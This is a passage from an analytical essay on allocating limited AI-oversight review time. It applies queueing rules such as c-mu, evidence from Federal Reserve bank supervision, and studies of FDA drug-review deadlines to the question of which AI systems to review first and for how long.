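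Because the rule favours short reviews, it also reduces the average time to a finished review. In the example, that average falls from 10.5 weeks to six.

### What the c-mu rule assumes

The swapping argument covers a fixed set of cases, but new cases keep arriving. Mandelbaum and Stolyar (2003) credit D. R. Cox and W. L. Smith with proving in 1961 that the rule is still the best fixed priority order for one reviewer when cases arrive at random and harm grows in proportion to the wait. AI oversight departs from the rule's assumptions in several ways, some of which change which case should go first.

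The rule assumes that finishing a review ends the harm. If the reviewer might find nothing, or the developer might ignore the findings, c should be the harm the review is expected to prevent. Suppose a review of B has a one-in-five chance of leading to a fix, while a review of A always leads to one. Then B's c falls to 6, as does its ratio, so A should go first. A team that cannot restrict a system should therefore rank it by both its danger and the chance that its developer will cooperate.

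The ranking also treats cases as separate. If 50 products share a model and a flaw in it causes 5 units of harm a week in each, the c for reviewing the model is 250, even though each product looks minor on its own. If specialists such as biologists are the bottleneck, s should count only their hours, and a case that needs no biologist does not compete for their time.

Another assumption is that harm per week stays constant. Under the plain rule, A may never be reviewed if a case like B, with its higher ratio, arrives every week. Van Mieghem's generalised rule replaces c with the current harm from one more week's delay, which can rise as a case waits. If A's weekly harm starts at 100 and rises by 20 each week, its ratio climbs from 10 to 30 in ten weeks, and it then competes with new cases like B. Van Mieghem proved that this rule is close to optimal near full capacity when the harm from delay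 rises in this way. Within a class of similar cases, the reviewer takes the oldest first.

Finally, the rule assumes that cases stay in the queue until someone reviews them, but AI products often disappear sooner. Suppose system C causes 60 units of harm a week and takes one week to review, but its developer will probably retire it in three weeks. The c-mu rule puts C ahead of B. If the queue is so overloaded that only one of them will ever get a review, B is the better choice, because it would cause 1,560 units of harm over a year, while C would cause only about 180 before it is retired. Queueing theorists have a version of the rule for this situation that ranks cases by expected remaining harm divided by review time.

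### When the scores are wrong or uncertain

Errors in the scores can reverse the order of cases. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies queues in which a machine-learning model predicts each case's class. Following the c-mu rule as if every prediction were correct leads to poor decisions, because the harm depends on the case's true class. The paper's corrected rule uses the model's known error rates to average over the possible true classes.

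Suppose a dangerous system causes 100 units of harm a week and a safe one causes 5. Suppose also that 40% of the systems labelled "high risk" are dangerous, as are 5% of those labelled "low risk". A high-risk review takes six weeks and a low-risk review takes one.

| Label | Harm if the label is right | Ratio | Expected harm | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 16.7 | 43 | 7.2 |
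| Low risk | 5 | 5 | 9.75 | 9.75 |

Once the labels' error rates are included, the low-risk system goes before the high-risk one, because a quick check has a fair chance of catching a mislabelled system. The order would be reversed if the reviewer trusted the labels. To use this correction, a team needs to know how often its low-risk labels are wrong, which it can only learn by examining some of the systems it rated low.

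The corrected rule is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. In a simulated moderation queue built from real online comments, it outperformed the best of 672 configurations of a deep-learning scheduler. A team whose main problem is mislabelled cases probably does not need sophisticated scheduling software.

Harm can also be uncertain because it depends on future events. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies content moderation on social media, where software removes clear violations and sends doubtful posts to human reviewers. The harm from a bad post grows with its views, and nobody knows in advance which posts will go viral.

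In their example, a reviewer can check one post per period, and each period brings one text post and one video. Leaving a text post unreviewed causes a loss of 2 in each of five periods, or 10 in total. For half the videos, the loss is 3 in the first period and nothing afterwards. For the other half, it is 3 in the first period and 6 in each of the next four, or 27 in total. A new video therefore has a larger immediate loss than a new text post (3 against 2) and a larger average lifetime loss (15 against 10). A reviewer who ranks posts by either measure always picks the video, so every text post goes unreviewed, at an average loss of 10 per period.

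The reviewer does better by letting each video run for one period. If the video takes off, the reviewer checks it next; otherwise, the reviewer checks a new text post. Every video now causes a loss of 3, but only half the text posts go unreviewed, which adds an average loss of 5 per period. The total loss falls from 10 to 8.

Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a practical rule that caps the predicted future views of any post, so that a remote chance of enormous popularity does not dominate the ranking. They tested it on the viewing histories of real YouTube videos, with made-up probabilities that each video violated policy. The rule prevented as many views of violating videos as platforms' current ordering rules, with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

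An AI team could use the same approach for a new product with few users, waiting to see whether people adopt it before spending weeks on a review. This makes sense only if the harm in the meantime is small and reversible. It would be a bad way to handle a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It would also fail for a model whose developer is about to publish the weights, because a review loses most of its value once the weights are out. Such a case needs a deadline, which a ranking by weekly harm does not provide.

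### A simulated supervisor

Cebrian and colleagues compared four ordering rules on their simulated inbox of reports from users, crowdsourcing and experts. The supervisor observes the workload for three months and then receives enough capacity for half of it. Utilisation is therefore about two, and roughly half the work goes undone whatever the order. The researchers ran each rule 100 times, and each run covers 15 months, including the observation period.

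Each report has a potential damage and an "accessibility" between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. The priority score is

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

The mixed rule multiplies this score by a measure of how much the report adds to the variety of risks the supervisor deals with that month.

| Rule | Mean potential damage of processed reports | Mean work per report | Damage per unit of work |
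|---|---|---|---|
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Mixed across risk types | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |

The last column, damage divided by work, is the fairer comparison, because a supervisor who takes on harder reports gets through fewer of them. Priority order beats the mixed rule by 22% on mean damage per report but by only 6% on damage per unit of work, so the mixed rule gives up very little in exchange for its wider coverage. Both do at least twice as well as first come, first served on damage per unit of work.

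The difference between random order and first come, first served is probably due to chance. Neither rule takes damage into account, so their long-run averages should be the same, but a few very large values can shift an average a lot. Under priority order, one processed report in 100 had a potential damage above 6,200, which is 11 times the mean.

Cebrian and colleagues did not test the c-mu rule itself. Their formula for priority order selects the set of reports with the highest total score that fits within the month's capacity, which would favour quick reports much as the c-mu rule does. But the reports processed under priority order took more work than average, so the simulation seems to have simply taken the highest-scoring reports first.

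To apply the c-mu rule to these scores, a supervisor would first have to remove the logarithm. A report with an expected harm of 1,000 that takes ten units of work should go ahead of one with an expected harm of 30 that takes one unit, because handling the first prevents 100 units of harm per unit of work and handling the second prevents 30. Their priority scores are 6.9 and 3.4. Dividing those scores by the work gives 0.69 and 3.4, which would wrongly put the second report first.

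### When ignored users stop reporting

The choice of rule may also affect which reports arrive in future. Cebrian and colleagues modelled this by giving each source a willingness to report, which changes every month:

new willingness = old willingness × [1 + g × (share processed − share expected)]

Here g sets how quickly people react. Suppose users expect the supervisor to deal with half their reports, it deals with only a fifth, and g is 0.2. Their willingness to report then falls by 6% a month and halves in about 11 months. In the researchers' simulations, as attention shifted towards expert reports, experts became more willing to report, while ordinary users and crowdsourcing participants became less willing.

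In the simulation, only ordinary users report problems with user experience and content moderation, and only experts report problems with AI alignment and interpretability. As users lose interest, the supervisor receives fewer reports of the problems that only they notice. A team that estimates likelihood from the number of reports would then lower its scores for those problems and mistake the drop in complaints for an improvement. Security and alignment problems became rarer in the simulation as the supervisor dealt with them, while user-experience and content-moderation problems came back.

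The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers assumed it rather than estimating it from real reporters' behaviour. They also kept willingness between 0.5 and 1.5, so even the most neglected users in the model keep reporting at half their original rate. Real users might stop reporting altogether. A supervisor could look for the effect by tracking how many people report again after hearing nothing about their first report, and could perhaps reduce it by briefly replying to reports it has no time to investigate.

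### How far the assumptions decide the result

The supervisor in the simulation finds more damage in expert reports largely because the researchers assigned those reports more potential damage. The average of 205 under random order is consistent with a mean potential damage of about 50 for a user report, 200 for a crowdsourced report and 1,000 for an expert report. On those figures, experts send 12% of the reports but account for 58% of the potential damage before the supervisor makes any choice, so any rule that sorts by damage will favour their reports.

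Experts' reports look less attractive once accessibility and work are included. The problems experts report are harder to exploit (mean accessibility is 0.29, against 0.71 for users' reports) and take five times as much work. The researchers' supplement gives lower damage settings for crowdsourced and expert reports than the main text does. The table divides the average of accessibility × damage by the average work under both sets of damage settings.

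| Source | Mean work | Harm per unit of work, main text | Harm per unit of work, supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Crowdsourcing | 9 | 11.3 | 8.5 |
| Experts | 26 | 11.1 | 5.6 |

With the main settings, an hour spent on a typical expert report prevents no more harm than an hour on a typical crowdsourced one. With the supplement's settings, expert reports prevent the least harm per hour. These are averages, so a supervisor who can recognise the rare expert report of very serious harm should still take it early. But a rule such as "experts first" depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The advantage of ranking by harm over ignoring it is much more robust, provided the scores bear some relation to actual harm.

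Cebrian and colleagues tried to check their results against WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They simulated a supervisor working through the 152,296 conversations identified as toxic, either in order of priority or first come, first served. The supervisor reached the conversations with high potential damage sooner under priority order than under first come, first served. They did not test the mixed rule or random order.

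This result was almost inevitable, because the researchers calculated potential damage from the scores of Detoxify, a program that detects toxic language, and then used that damage to set the priorities. They also calculated the work from Detoxify's scores, and accessibility from the length of the conversation. The conversations are real, but the test contains no separate record of whether any of them led to harm. Detoxify could give a high score to a string of insults and a score close to zero to a polite request for help with a weapon. A smaller test on 10,165 reports from another collection, ToxicChat, has a similar weakness. The mean priority score was 0.63 under priority order and 0.57 without it, which shows that sorting by a score selects reports with higher scores. To find out whether the ranking reduces harm, a supervisor would have to compare it with a measure that isn't part of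 the score, such as how often a review leads a developer to fix a serious problem.

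## Dividing review hours: evidence from bank supervision

A reviewer can use a ranking to choose which system to review next, but a team also has to decide how many hours to give each system. Bank supervisors make this choice every year. They examine nearly every bank eventually, so they mostly decide how closely to look at each one. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had access to examiners' time records and could estimate what the hours achieved. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI systems.

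### Equalising the last hour

To prevent the most harm, weighted by how much each kind matters, a team should divide its review hours so that the last hour spent on each system prevents the same amount of weighted harm. If the last hour on one system prevents more than the last hour on another, moving an hour from the second system to the first reduces the total weighted harm.

Suppose a team has 600 hours a year to divide among three systems in blocks of 100. The table shows how much harm each successive block prevents.

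| System | Harm without review | First block | Second block | Third block | Fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 150 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The team does best by picking the six most valuable blocks, three for B, two for A and one for C, which together prevent 147 units of harm. Giving four blocks to A and two to B would prevent only 130. A causes the most harm, but reviewers can do less about it, perhaps because its developer ignores most of their findings. Even C, the safest system, is worth one block, because moving that block to A would prevent 10 more units of harm at A but 12 fewer at C.

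A seventh block would prevent 10 units of harm, or 0.1 units an hour. Economists call this rate the shadow cost of the team's time. It is the harm that one more hour would prevent, and so also the harm that goes unprevented when the team spends an hour elsewhere. If the team had only 300 hours, the next block would prevent 20 units, and the shadow cost would be twice as high.

The c-mu rule is for ordering reviews whose lengths are already fixed. Here the team chooses how long each review lasts, so it needs to know how quickly the benefit of further review declines, which a risk score does not measure.

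### A model of the supervisor's choice

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, estimated those benefits for US banks. They used the hours that Federal Reserve staff reported each week from 1998 to 2014 for 769 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $1 billion in assets. Companies with less than $10 billion received about 310 hours a year on average, and larger ones about 6,900. The records do not cover all twelve Federal Reserve districts until 2006.

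In their model, the supervisors in each district have a fixed number of hours. They divide those hours to minimise the weighted sum of the banks' chances of distress. For each bank,

probability of distress = Φ(r − γ × ln(hours) + αγ × ln(assets))

Here r is the bank's own riskiness, γ measures how effective supervision is, and α measures how quickly the hours a bank needs grow with its size. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the index in brackets into a probability. The logarithm gives supervision hours diminishing returns, since going from 100 hours to 200 lowers the index as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

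At the best division, every bank in the district satisfies

weight × γ × φ(index) / hours = shadow cost

The left side is the weighted fall in the chance of distress from one more hour, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the bank's index. When the probability of distress is below one half, as it always was in the researchers' data, a riskier bank sits closer to the middle of the curve, where φ is higher, so it should get more hours. Above one half, φ falls as risk rises, so an extra hour lowers the chance of distress by less.

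The researchers did not decide how much each bank's distress should count. They inferred the weights from how supervisors had actually divided their time.

### Why closely examined banks look worse

Supervisors spend more hours on riskier banks. A bank rated 3, on a scale where 5 is the worst, received about 3.7 times as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1. A simple comparison of hours and distress could therefore make it look as if supervision causes distress.

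Comparing only banks with the same rating does not solve the problem, because examiners hear bad news between ratings and spend more time on those banks. When Eisenbach and colleagues compared banks of the same size and rating without further correction, extra hours appeared to have no effect on severe stress. A company that plotted review hours against incidents for its AI products could get a similar result and wrongly conclude that its reviews do not help.

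To get around this, the researchers used three instrumental variables, which are factors that change how many hours a bank gets but don't otherwise affect its chance of distress.

Each district has its own examiners. When other banks in a district needed more attention, a given bank got less, even if nothing about it had changed. The workload in other districts made little difference to the hours a bank received, which supports the assumption that hours are scarce within each district.

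The largest banks in each district receive about 86% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size and rating that are not among the largest in theirs. A bank can therefore get more attention because the other banks in its district are smaller.

Simple, well-rated banks with less than $10 billion in assets need an examination only every two years. An extra examination in one year roughly halves the review hours such a bank gets the next year.

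Each instrument could be flawed. A regional slump might both overload examiners and hurt the bank, and the largest bank in a district might differ from its matches in ways the data don't capture. The calendar looks the most reliable, but supervisors examine these banks more often than the minimum about 20% of the time, possibly because something worries them. The researchers controlled for ratings and found similar results when they added controls for risk and district. A single hidden flaw is also less likely to explain both results, because the calendar mostly affects small banks and district rank mostly affects large ones.

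### What extra hours achieved

The main outcome is "severe stress", meaning that a bank fails or has a rating of 4 or 5 at some point in the following year. The table gives the estimates that combine the available instruments.

| Outcome in the next year | Average probability | Change with 100% more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Severe stress | 5.3% | −2.3 points |
| Failure | 0.5% | −1.2 points |
| Very low return on assets | 10.3% | −2.0 points |

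The separate estimates for severe stress are −1.9 points using the workload at other banks, −3.0 using the calendar and −5.9 using district rank. The differences between them are not statistically significant.

These figures are inexact because Eisenbach and colleagues treat a 100% increase in hours as one unit of the natural logarithm of hours, which is really a 2.7-fold increase. On their slope, an exact doubling would cut severe stress by about 1.6 points, which is still a large effect at 30% of the average. The estimated 1.2-point fall in the probability of failure is impossible, since that probability is only 0.5%. The estimates are more reliable for small changes in hours than for doublings.

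The effect also varies widely with a bank's rating. The same percentage increase in hours cuts severe stress by about 8 points at the worst-rated banks and by almost nothing at banks rated 1. (The paper's introduction reports the 8-point effect for banks rated 4 or 5, but its results section reports it for banks rated 3 or worse.) Risky banks already get several times as many hours, so the same percentage increase adds more hours there, and the gain per hour differs less between banks.

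Supervisors did give risky banks more time, but less than would be optimal under the model. Their choices imply that they gave less weight to distress at a risky bank than at a safe one, which weakened their response to risk by about 30%. They may have worried too much about unlikely failures, or underestimated how much trouble the weak banks were in. Equalising the value of the last hour spent on each bank would therefore have moved time towards the riskiest ones. Among AI systems, the same rule could move time away from a risky system if its developer will not act on the findings.

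Extra supervision changed the worst outcomes more than the typical ones. For example, banks became less likely to have very large provisions for bad loans, while the effects on averages were smaller or insignificant. If AI review works the same way, a safety team that tracks average output quality could miss most of the effect of its reviews.

### Economies of scale

Larger banks take more hours to supervise, but the hours grow more slowly than the bank's size. Estimates of α range from 0.52 to 0.76, depending on the outcome. With the paper's rounded figure of 0.6, a bank that is 10% larger needs about 6% more hours to have the same chance of distress. By the same formula, splitting a bank into two equal halves would raise the total hours needed by about 32%.

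In practice, hours rose almost one for one with bank size. Eisenbach and colleagues conclude that supervisors cared disproportionately about distress at large banks. But the estimate of this growth depends on the method. In the early version that the same three economists described for Liberty Street Economics in 2016, a bank twice the size received 62% more hours. The 2021 paper's basic estimate implies 94% more.

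These savings may not carry over to AI. Part of the saving may arise because a large bank spreads its loans over many borrowers and is safer to begin with, and the researchers cannot separate this effect from any advantage in supervising a large bank. Having more users does not diversify a model in this way, because they all depend on the same weights.

### Other ways to divide the hours

The researchers used the model to estimate what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had hired earlier or divided its hours differently. The table shows the change in the average probability of severe stress, in percentage points.

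| Alternative | Every bank counts equally | Banks count in proportion to assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 staffing from 2007 onwards | −0.78 | −0.49 |
| One national pool of hours | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| No shift to large banks after 2008 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| No extra hours for the largest banks in each district | −0.57 | +0.01 |
| No reduced weight on risky banks | −0.17 | −0.03 |

The changes in the bottom row are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither are the −0.04 and the +0.01.

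The top row measures the effect of hiring too late. Supervisory staff grew by about half after the 2008 crisis, but the banks' problems grew faster. The shadow cost of a supervisory hour rose by more than 50% between 2006 and 2009 and returned to about its old level only in 2014. Having the 2014 staff in 2007 would have cut bank distress by about 10% over the following years, with the largest effects in 2007 and 2008. An AI overseer could make the same mistake if it waits for a wave of incidents before hiring.

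The shift of supervisory hours to large banks is harder to judge. After 2008, hours at banks with more than $10 billion in assets rose by about 90%, while hours at smaller banks of a given size and risk fell by more than 20%. The shift lowered the chance of severe stress by about 0.12 percentage points at the average large bank and raised it by 1.10 percentage points at the average small one. Because there are many more small banks, the average chance across all banks rose.

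Supervisors can reasonably reply that the failure of a large bank can damage other banks and the wider economy, so fewer large failures may justify a higher average. On the averages above, the shift's benefits equal its harms if distress at a large bank does about 40 times as much harm as distress at a small one. The shift raised severe stress by only 0.02 points when banks are weighted by assets. If the harm from distress grows somewhat faster than bank size, as many economists believe, the shift probably did more good than harm. Eisenbach and colleagues leave the choice of weights open.

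The same disagreement could arise over AI. A regulator that moves hours from 40 small models to the four largest may raise the number of incidents and still reduce the total harm, but only if incidents involving the large models are much worse. Bank supervisors know each bank's assets. For AI models, the number of users might serve as a rough substitute, though it would understate the danger of a little-used model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

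### The largest bank in each district

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) introduced the use of district rank in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. They matched the largest banks in each district with banks of similar size, complexity and lending that were not among the largest in their own districts. The top-ranked banks received more attention and had 15% to 25% lower shares of non-performing loans (loans on which borrowers have fallen behind). A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. The difference in risk was greater in downturns, when a bank failure does more damage.

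Hirtle and colleagues found no meaningful difference in profits and no significant slowdown in growth at the banks that received extra attention. This weakens the objection that closer supervision makes banks safer only by making them lend less. The finding is only weak evidence of how AI review would affect developers, since a bank can keep lending during an examination, while a safety team may delay a launch.

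Attention that helps the banks receiving it might do more good at other banks. According to the fourth row of the table, spreading the extra hours across each district would have cut average severe stress by 0.57 points and left the asset-weighted average almost unchanged. The examiners' time at the top banks was useful, but their last hours there prevented fewer cases of distress than they would have at smaller banks. A safety team that evaluates a review programme only on the systems it covers would miss this kind of loss. National AI authorities may incur the same loss if each gives extra attention to the largest AI company in its own country.

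### Would more supervisors be worth the money?

Eisenbach and colleagues also roughly calculated whether hiring more supervisors would be worthwhile. Raising the budgets of the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank supervisors by 1% would have cost $47 million in 2017. On their estimates, 1% more hours would lower the probability of failure by 0.012 percentage points. That reduction would save about $270 million a year, given $19 trillion of bank assets and bankruptcy costs of 12%.

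That figure is probably too high, because it applies the effect at an average bank to every dollar of assets, and most assets belong to large banks that seldom fail. The failure rate is 0.53% when every bank counts equally but only 0.08% when banks are weighted by assets. If extra hours reduce both rates by the same proportion, the saving falls to about $41 million, slightly less than the cost. But the calculation leaves out the damage a failure does to other banks and the economy, which is one of the main reasons to supervise banks. The case for more staff therefore depends heavily on how large that damage is.

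### US supervision since 2025

The Federal Reserve has since begun to shrink its supervisory staff. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, announced that her division would go from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Fed's Bowman moves to reduce bank-supervision unit by about 30%*, 2025). Her predecessor, Michael Barr, argued that the cuts would make it harder for supervisors to act quickly and forcefully (Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount*, 2025). The cuts fall on Bowman's division in Washington, but most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so we cannot use the estimates of what an examiner's hour achieves to predict how much harm the cuts will do.

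New operating principles from November 2025 direct the Federal Reserve's examiners towards material financial risks and away from "check-the-box" compliance, according to Jones Day's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach to Supervision* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that banks will be able to self-certify that they have dealt with some issues. American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight* reports that examiners should also rely on other supervisors' work and conduct their own examinations only if such reliance is "impossible".

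The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made a similar change for community banks. In January 2026 it stopped requiring examination work that no statute or regulation mandates, as the OCC's *Examinations* (2025) explains. The law still requires a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months. Dinsmore's *OCC Follows Through on Regulatory Relief for Community Banks* cites flood insurance testing, which OCC policy had required more often than the law did.

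These changes make sense if the last hour spent on procedures prevents less harm than an hour spent on bad loans. But the gain comes from moving the hours, and a supervisor that also cuts staff may lose them instead. No one has shown which checks are worth least, and the time records that Eisenbach and colleagues used do not separate monitoring a bank from intervening in it. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may work partly by giving a bank's own risk managers more influence. If so, some work that looks procedural could be more valuable than it seems.

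In October 2026 the Fed's Bowman announced a plan to reorganise bank supervision into five regions, each with a single leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). The regions will take over the supervisory role of the twelve districts, though Reserve Bank employees will still do the work (杨, *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*). Bowman said she wants clearer accountability, and she cited a review that found examiners were slow to act before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

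Larger regions could also reduce the differences between districts that made up 38% of the variation in shadow cost in the 1998–2014 data. A single national pool of examiner hours would have cut asset-weighted severe stress by 0.24 points. Five regions might achieve part of that reduction, provided their leaders move examiners across the old district lines.

### Where "Minimal Oversight" would put AI review

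Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a similar kind of rule for AI systems that do work under review. The aim is to meet a quality target with as little oversight as possible, by concentrating attention where it improves quality most. If q is the share of a system's outputs that are correct before anyone fixes them, the rule makes its allocation proportional to

q × √(q × (1 − q))

This peaks at q = 0.75. Compared with a system at the peak, one that is right 20% of the time gets 25% as much, one that is right half the time gets 77%, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 64%.

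The formula allocates the amount of work an organisation hands to the AI system under supervision, not reviewer hours. By the paper's account of correction, a reviewer who catches a share c of errors improves an average output by (1 − q) × c. With c = 0.7, checking one output adds 0.175 at q = 0.75 but 0.56 at q = 0.2, so the gain from checking an output is largest for the weakest system. The formula gives weak systems less because it is better to delegate less work to them.

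The rule also treats every error as equally harmful. A system that summarises patient records correctly 99% of the time would get fewer review hours than one that writes slogans correctly 75% of the time, even if a bad summary could kill someone. The bank model avoids this by giving each institution a weight, and an AI version would need to weight each system too.

Two other results are more directly useful to a review team. The share of outputs that reviewers must check to reach a quality target p is

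share checked = (p − q) / [(1 − q) × c]

If a system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the target is 80% accuracy after review, reviewers must check at least 85% of outputs. If the required share is above 100%, no division of hours will meet the target with that system and those reviewers.

Azevedo also describes "masking", in which corrections hide how weak a system is. If a system is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, users see output that is right 90% of the time. A manager who looks only at the final output may withdraw the reviewers, and accuracy will then fall back to two-thirds. Bank supervisors face a similar problem when close supervision keeps a weak bank out of trouble. The remedy is to record what reviewers found before anyone corrected it.

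The evidence for the proposal comes from synthetic simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow, not from records of real hours and failures like those behind the bank estimates.

### The estimates that AI overseers lack

To divide hours by the bank method, an AI overseer would need a countable outcome comparable to severe stress, and enough cases of it. The bank sample contains about 290 cases of severe stress. If the 77 models forecast to be above the EU's compute threshold at the end of 2026 had serious problems at the same 5.3% rate, there would be about four cases a year, and the AI Office would need roughly 70 years to collect 290. A large company that reviews thousands of products could collect that many cases much sooner, if it agreed on what counts as a serious problem.

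The overseer would then need to know how much harm an extra hour prevents, and measuring that requires review hours to vary for reasons unrelated to risk. Besides the three instruments above, bank researchers have used the sudden loss of thrift examiners and the random inspection of Italian banks. An internal safety team can find similar variation. For instance, when a major launch takes reviewers away from other products for a month, the team could check whether those products later have more incidents than similar ones reviewed in quieter months.

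Two more unknowns are how the review hours needed grow with a system's size or use, and how much more an incident involving a widely used system should count. The first is a measurement problem, but the second is partly a value judgement that a regulator would have to make and defend.

Even without these estimates, a team can make a rough start by recording how many hours into a review each serious finding comes. Suppose a team completes 40 reviews a year at 800 hours each and learns that 90% of serious findings come in the first 500 hours. Stopping at 500 hours would free 12,000 hours, enough for 24 more reviews. If the extra systems were similar to the others, the team would make 44% more serious findings a year. But this counts findings rather than harm prevented, and if the flaws that take longest to find are also the most dangerous, the last 300 hours may be the most valuable part of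 the review.

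## Setting review deadlines: evidence from drug approval

A team can limit the work that goes into each review, for example by stopping at 500 hours, or it can set a deadline, which limits the calendar time however busy the reviewers are. The US drug regulator, the FDA, has worked to target dates for more than 30 years, and researchers can use its records to test whether decisions get worse as a date approaches.

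### The 1992 bargain

In the late 1980s the FDA took about two and a half years on average to approve a new drug. Patients waited, companies lost years of sales under patent, and AIDS activists protested outside the agency. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections.

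Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that fund drug review, and in return the FDA accepts target dates for its decisions. It agreed to decide within 12 months on standard drugs and within six months on priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. The FDA had to meet these targets for 55% of the applications it received in 1994, rising to 90% in 1997. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that the 1997 renewal cut the standard target to 10 months and left the priority target at six. Since 2012, the review period for most drugs with new active ingredients has started about two months after submission, once the FDA has checked that the application is complete.

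The targets apply to any decision, so the FDA also meets its target if it refuses a drug on time and tells the company what is missing. The company can then resubmit, which starts a new clock. A decision a day late counts the same as one a year late, so once a review has missed its date, finishing it soon does not help the agency reach the 90% goal.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

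### More staff or firmer dates?

The law added reviewers and deadlines together, so the fall in approval times does not show how much each contributed. Extra staff alone could explain much of it. Suppose a team spends an average of two weeks on each case and runs at 95% utilisation, with a mean wait of 38 weeks. If extra staff let it finish each case 10% faster, utilisation falls to 86% and the mean wait to about 12 weeks, even without a deadline. A deadline can only change which work people do first and when they stop, because it adds no reviewer hours.

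The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Carpenter and colleagues used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the chance that the FDA would approve a pending drug in each month of its review. Each extra employee was associated with a rise of about 0.1% in that chance, or roughly 10% for every 100 employees. In earlier work, Carpenter and three other researchers concluded that the number of staff mattered more than whether fees or taxes paid for them.

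With staffing held constant, approvals still clustered around the target date. The table shows how the chance of approval changed for priority drugs after the law set a six-month target. (The paper's ratios for the two periods are reciprocals of each other, so they appear to compare the same month before and after the law.)

| Month of review | Chance of approval after the law, relative to before |
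|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9.7 |

The increase in month six is about eight times the increase in month four. The high figure for month seven suggests that some reviews finished slightly late. These estimates are imprecise, which may explain the high figure for month nine.

Standard drugs provide better evidence that the dates caused the clustering, because their target moved. Approvals peaked in month 12 under the 12-month target and in month 10 after the 1997 renewal, although the drop in the months following the later target's peak was not statistically significant. More staff would speed up approvals in general, but it is hard to see why they would move the peak to the new target date.

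### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether the clustering affected safety. It compared what later happened to drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with what happened to drugs it approved at other times.

The odds that a drug later received a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high for the last-minute approvals (95% interval 1.2 to 20.5). The odds that its manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form, such as a particular tablet strength, were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The interval for warnings is wide because few drugs received one.

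The FDA disputed the result. Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the agency, and two colleagues replied that the data contained errors and the finding was not robust. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but said that the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 last-minute approvals later had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

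The corrected percentages imply about 13 drugs with serious problems in the first group and 11 in the second. Moving three of the 13 to the second group, for instance to correct wrong approval dates, would mean the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues used more years of data and controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, and the company's experience. The intervals below follow from its standard errors.

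| Later problem | Ratio, last-minute approvals to others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box warning (odds) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal (odds) | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (number) | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Discontinued dosage form (odds) | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The result for discontinued dosage forms, one of the firmest in 2008, shrank by more than half and lost statistical significance. The other three results held up. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli again reported clear errors in the data and missing controls. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

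There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch approvals, but the evidence that bunching makes drugs less safe is only suggestive, because it depends on few events and on data that the two sides never agreed on. Difficult applications also tend to use all the time available, so last-minute approvals might include more risky drugs even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching similar drugs and by comparing last-minute approvals with drugs approved at the same point in a review before 1992. The association between last-minute approval and safety problems remained, but matching cannot account for risks that nobody had recorded.

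### Work left to the end of a review

A reviewer short of time can cause harm even when approving a good drug, because reviewers also settle the dose, the warnings on the label and which patients should not take it. Much of this work comes at the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, staff worried about a rush to finalise labels.

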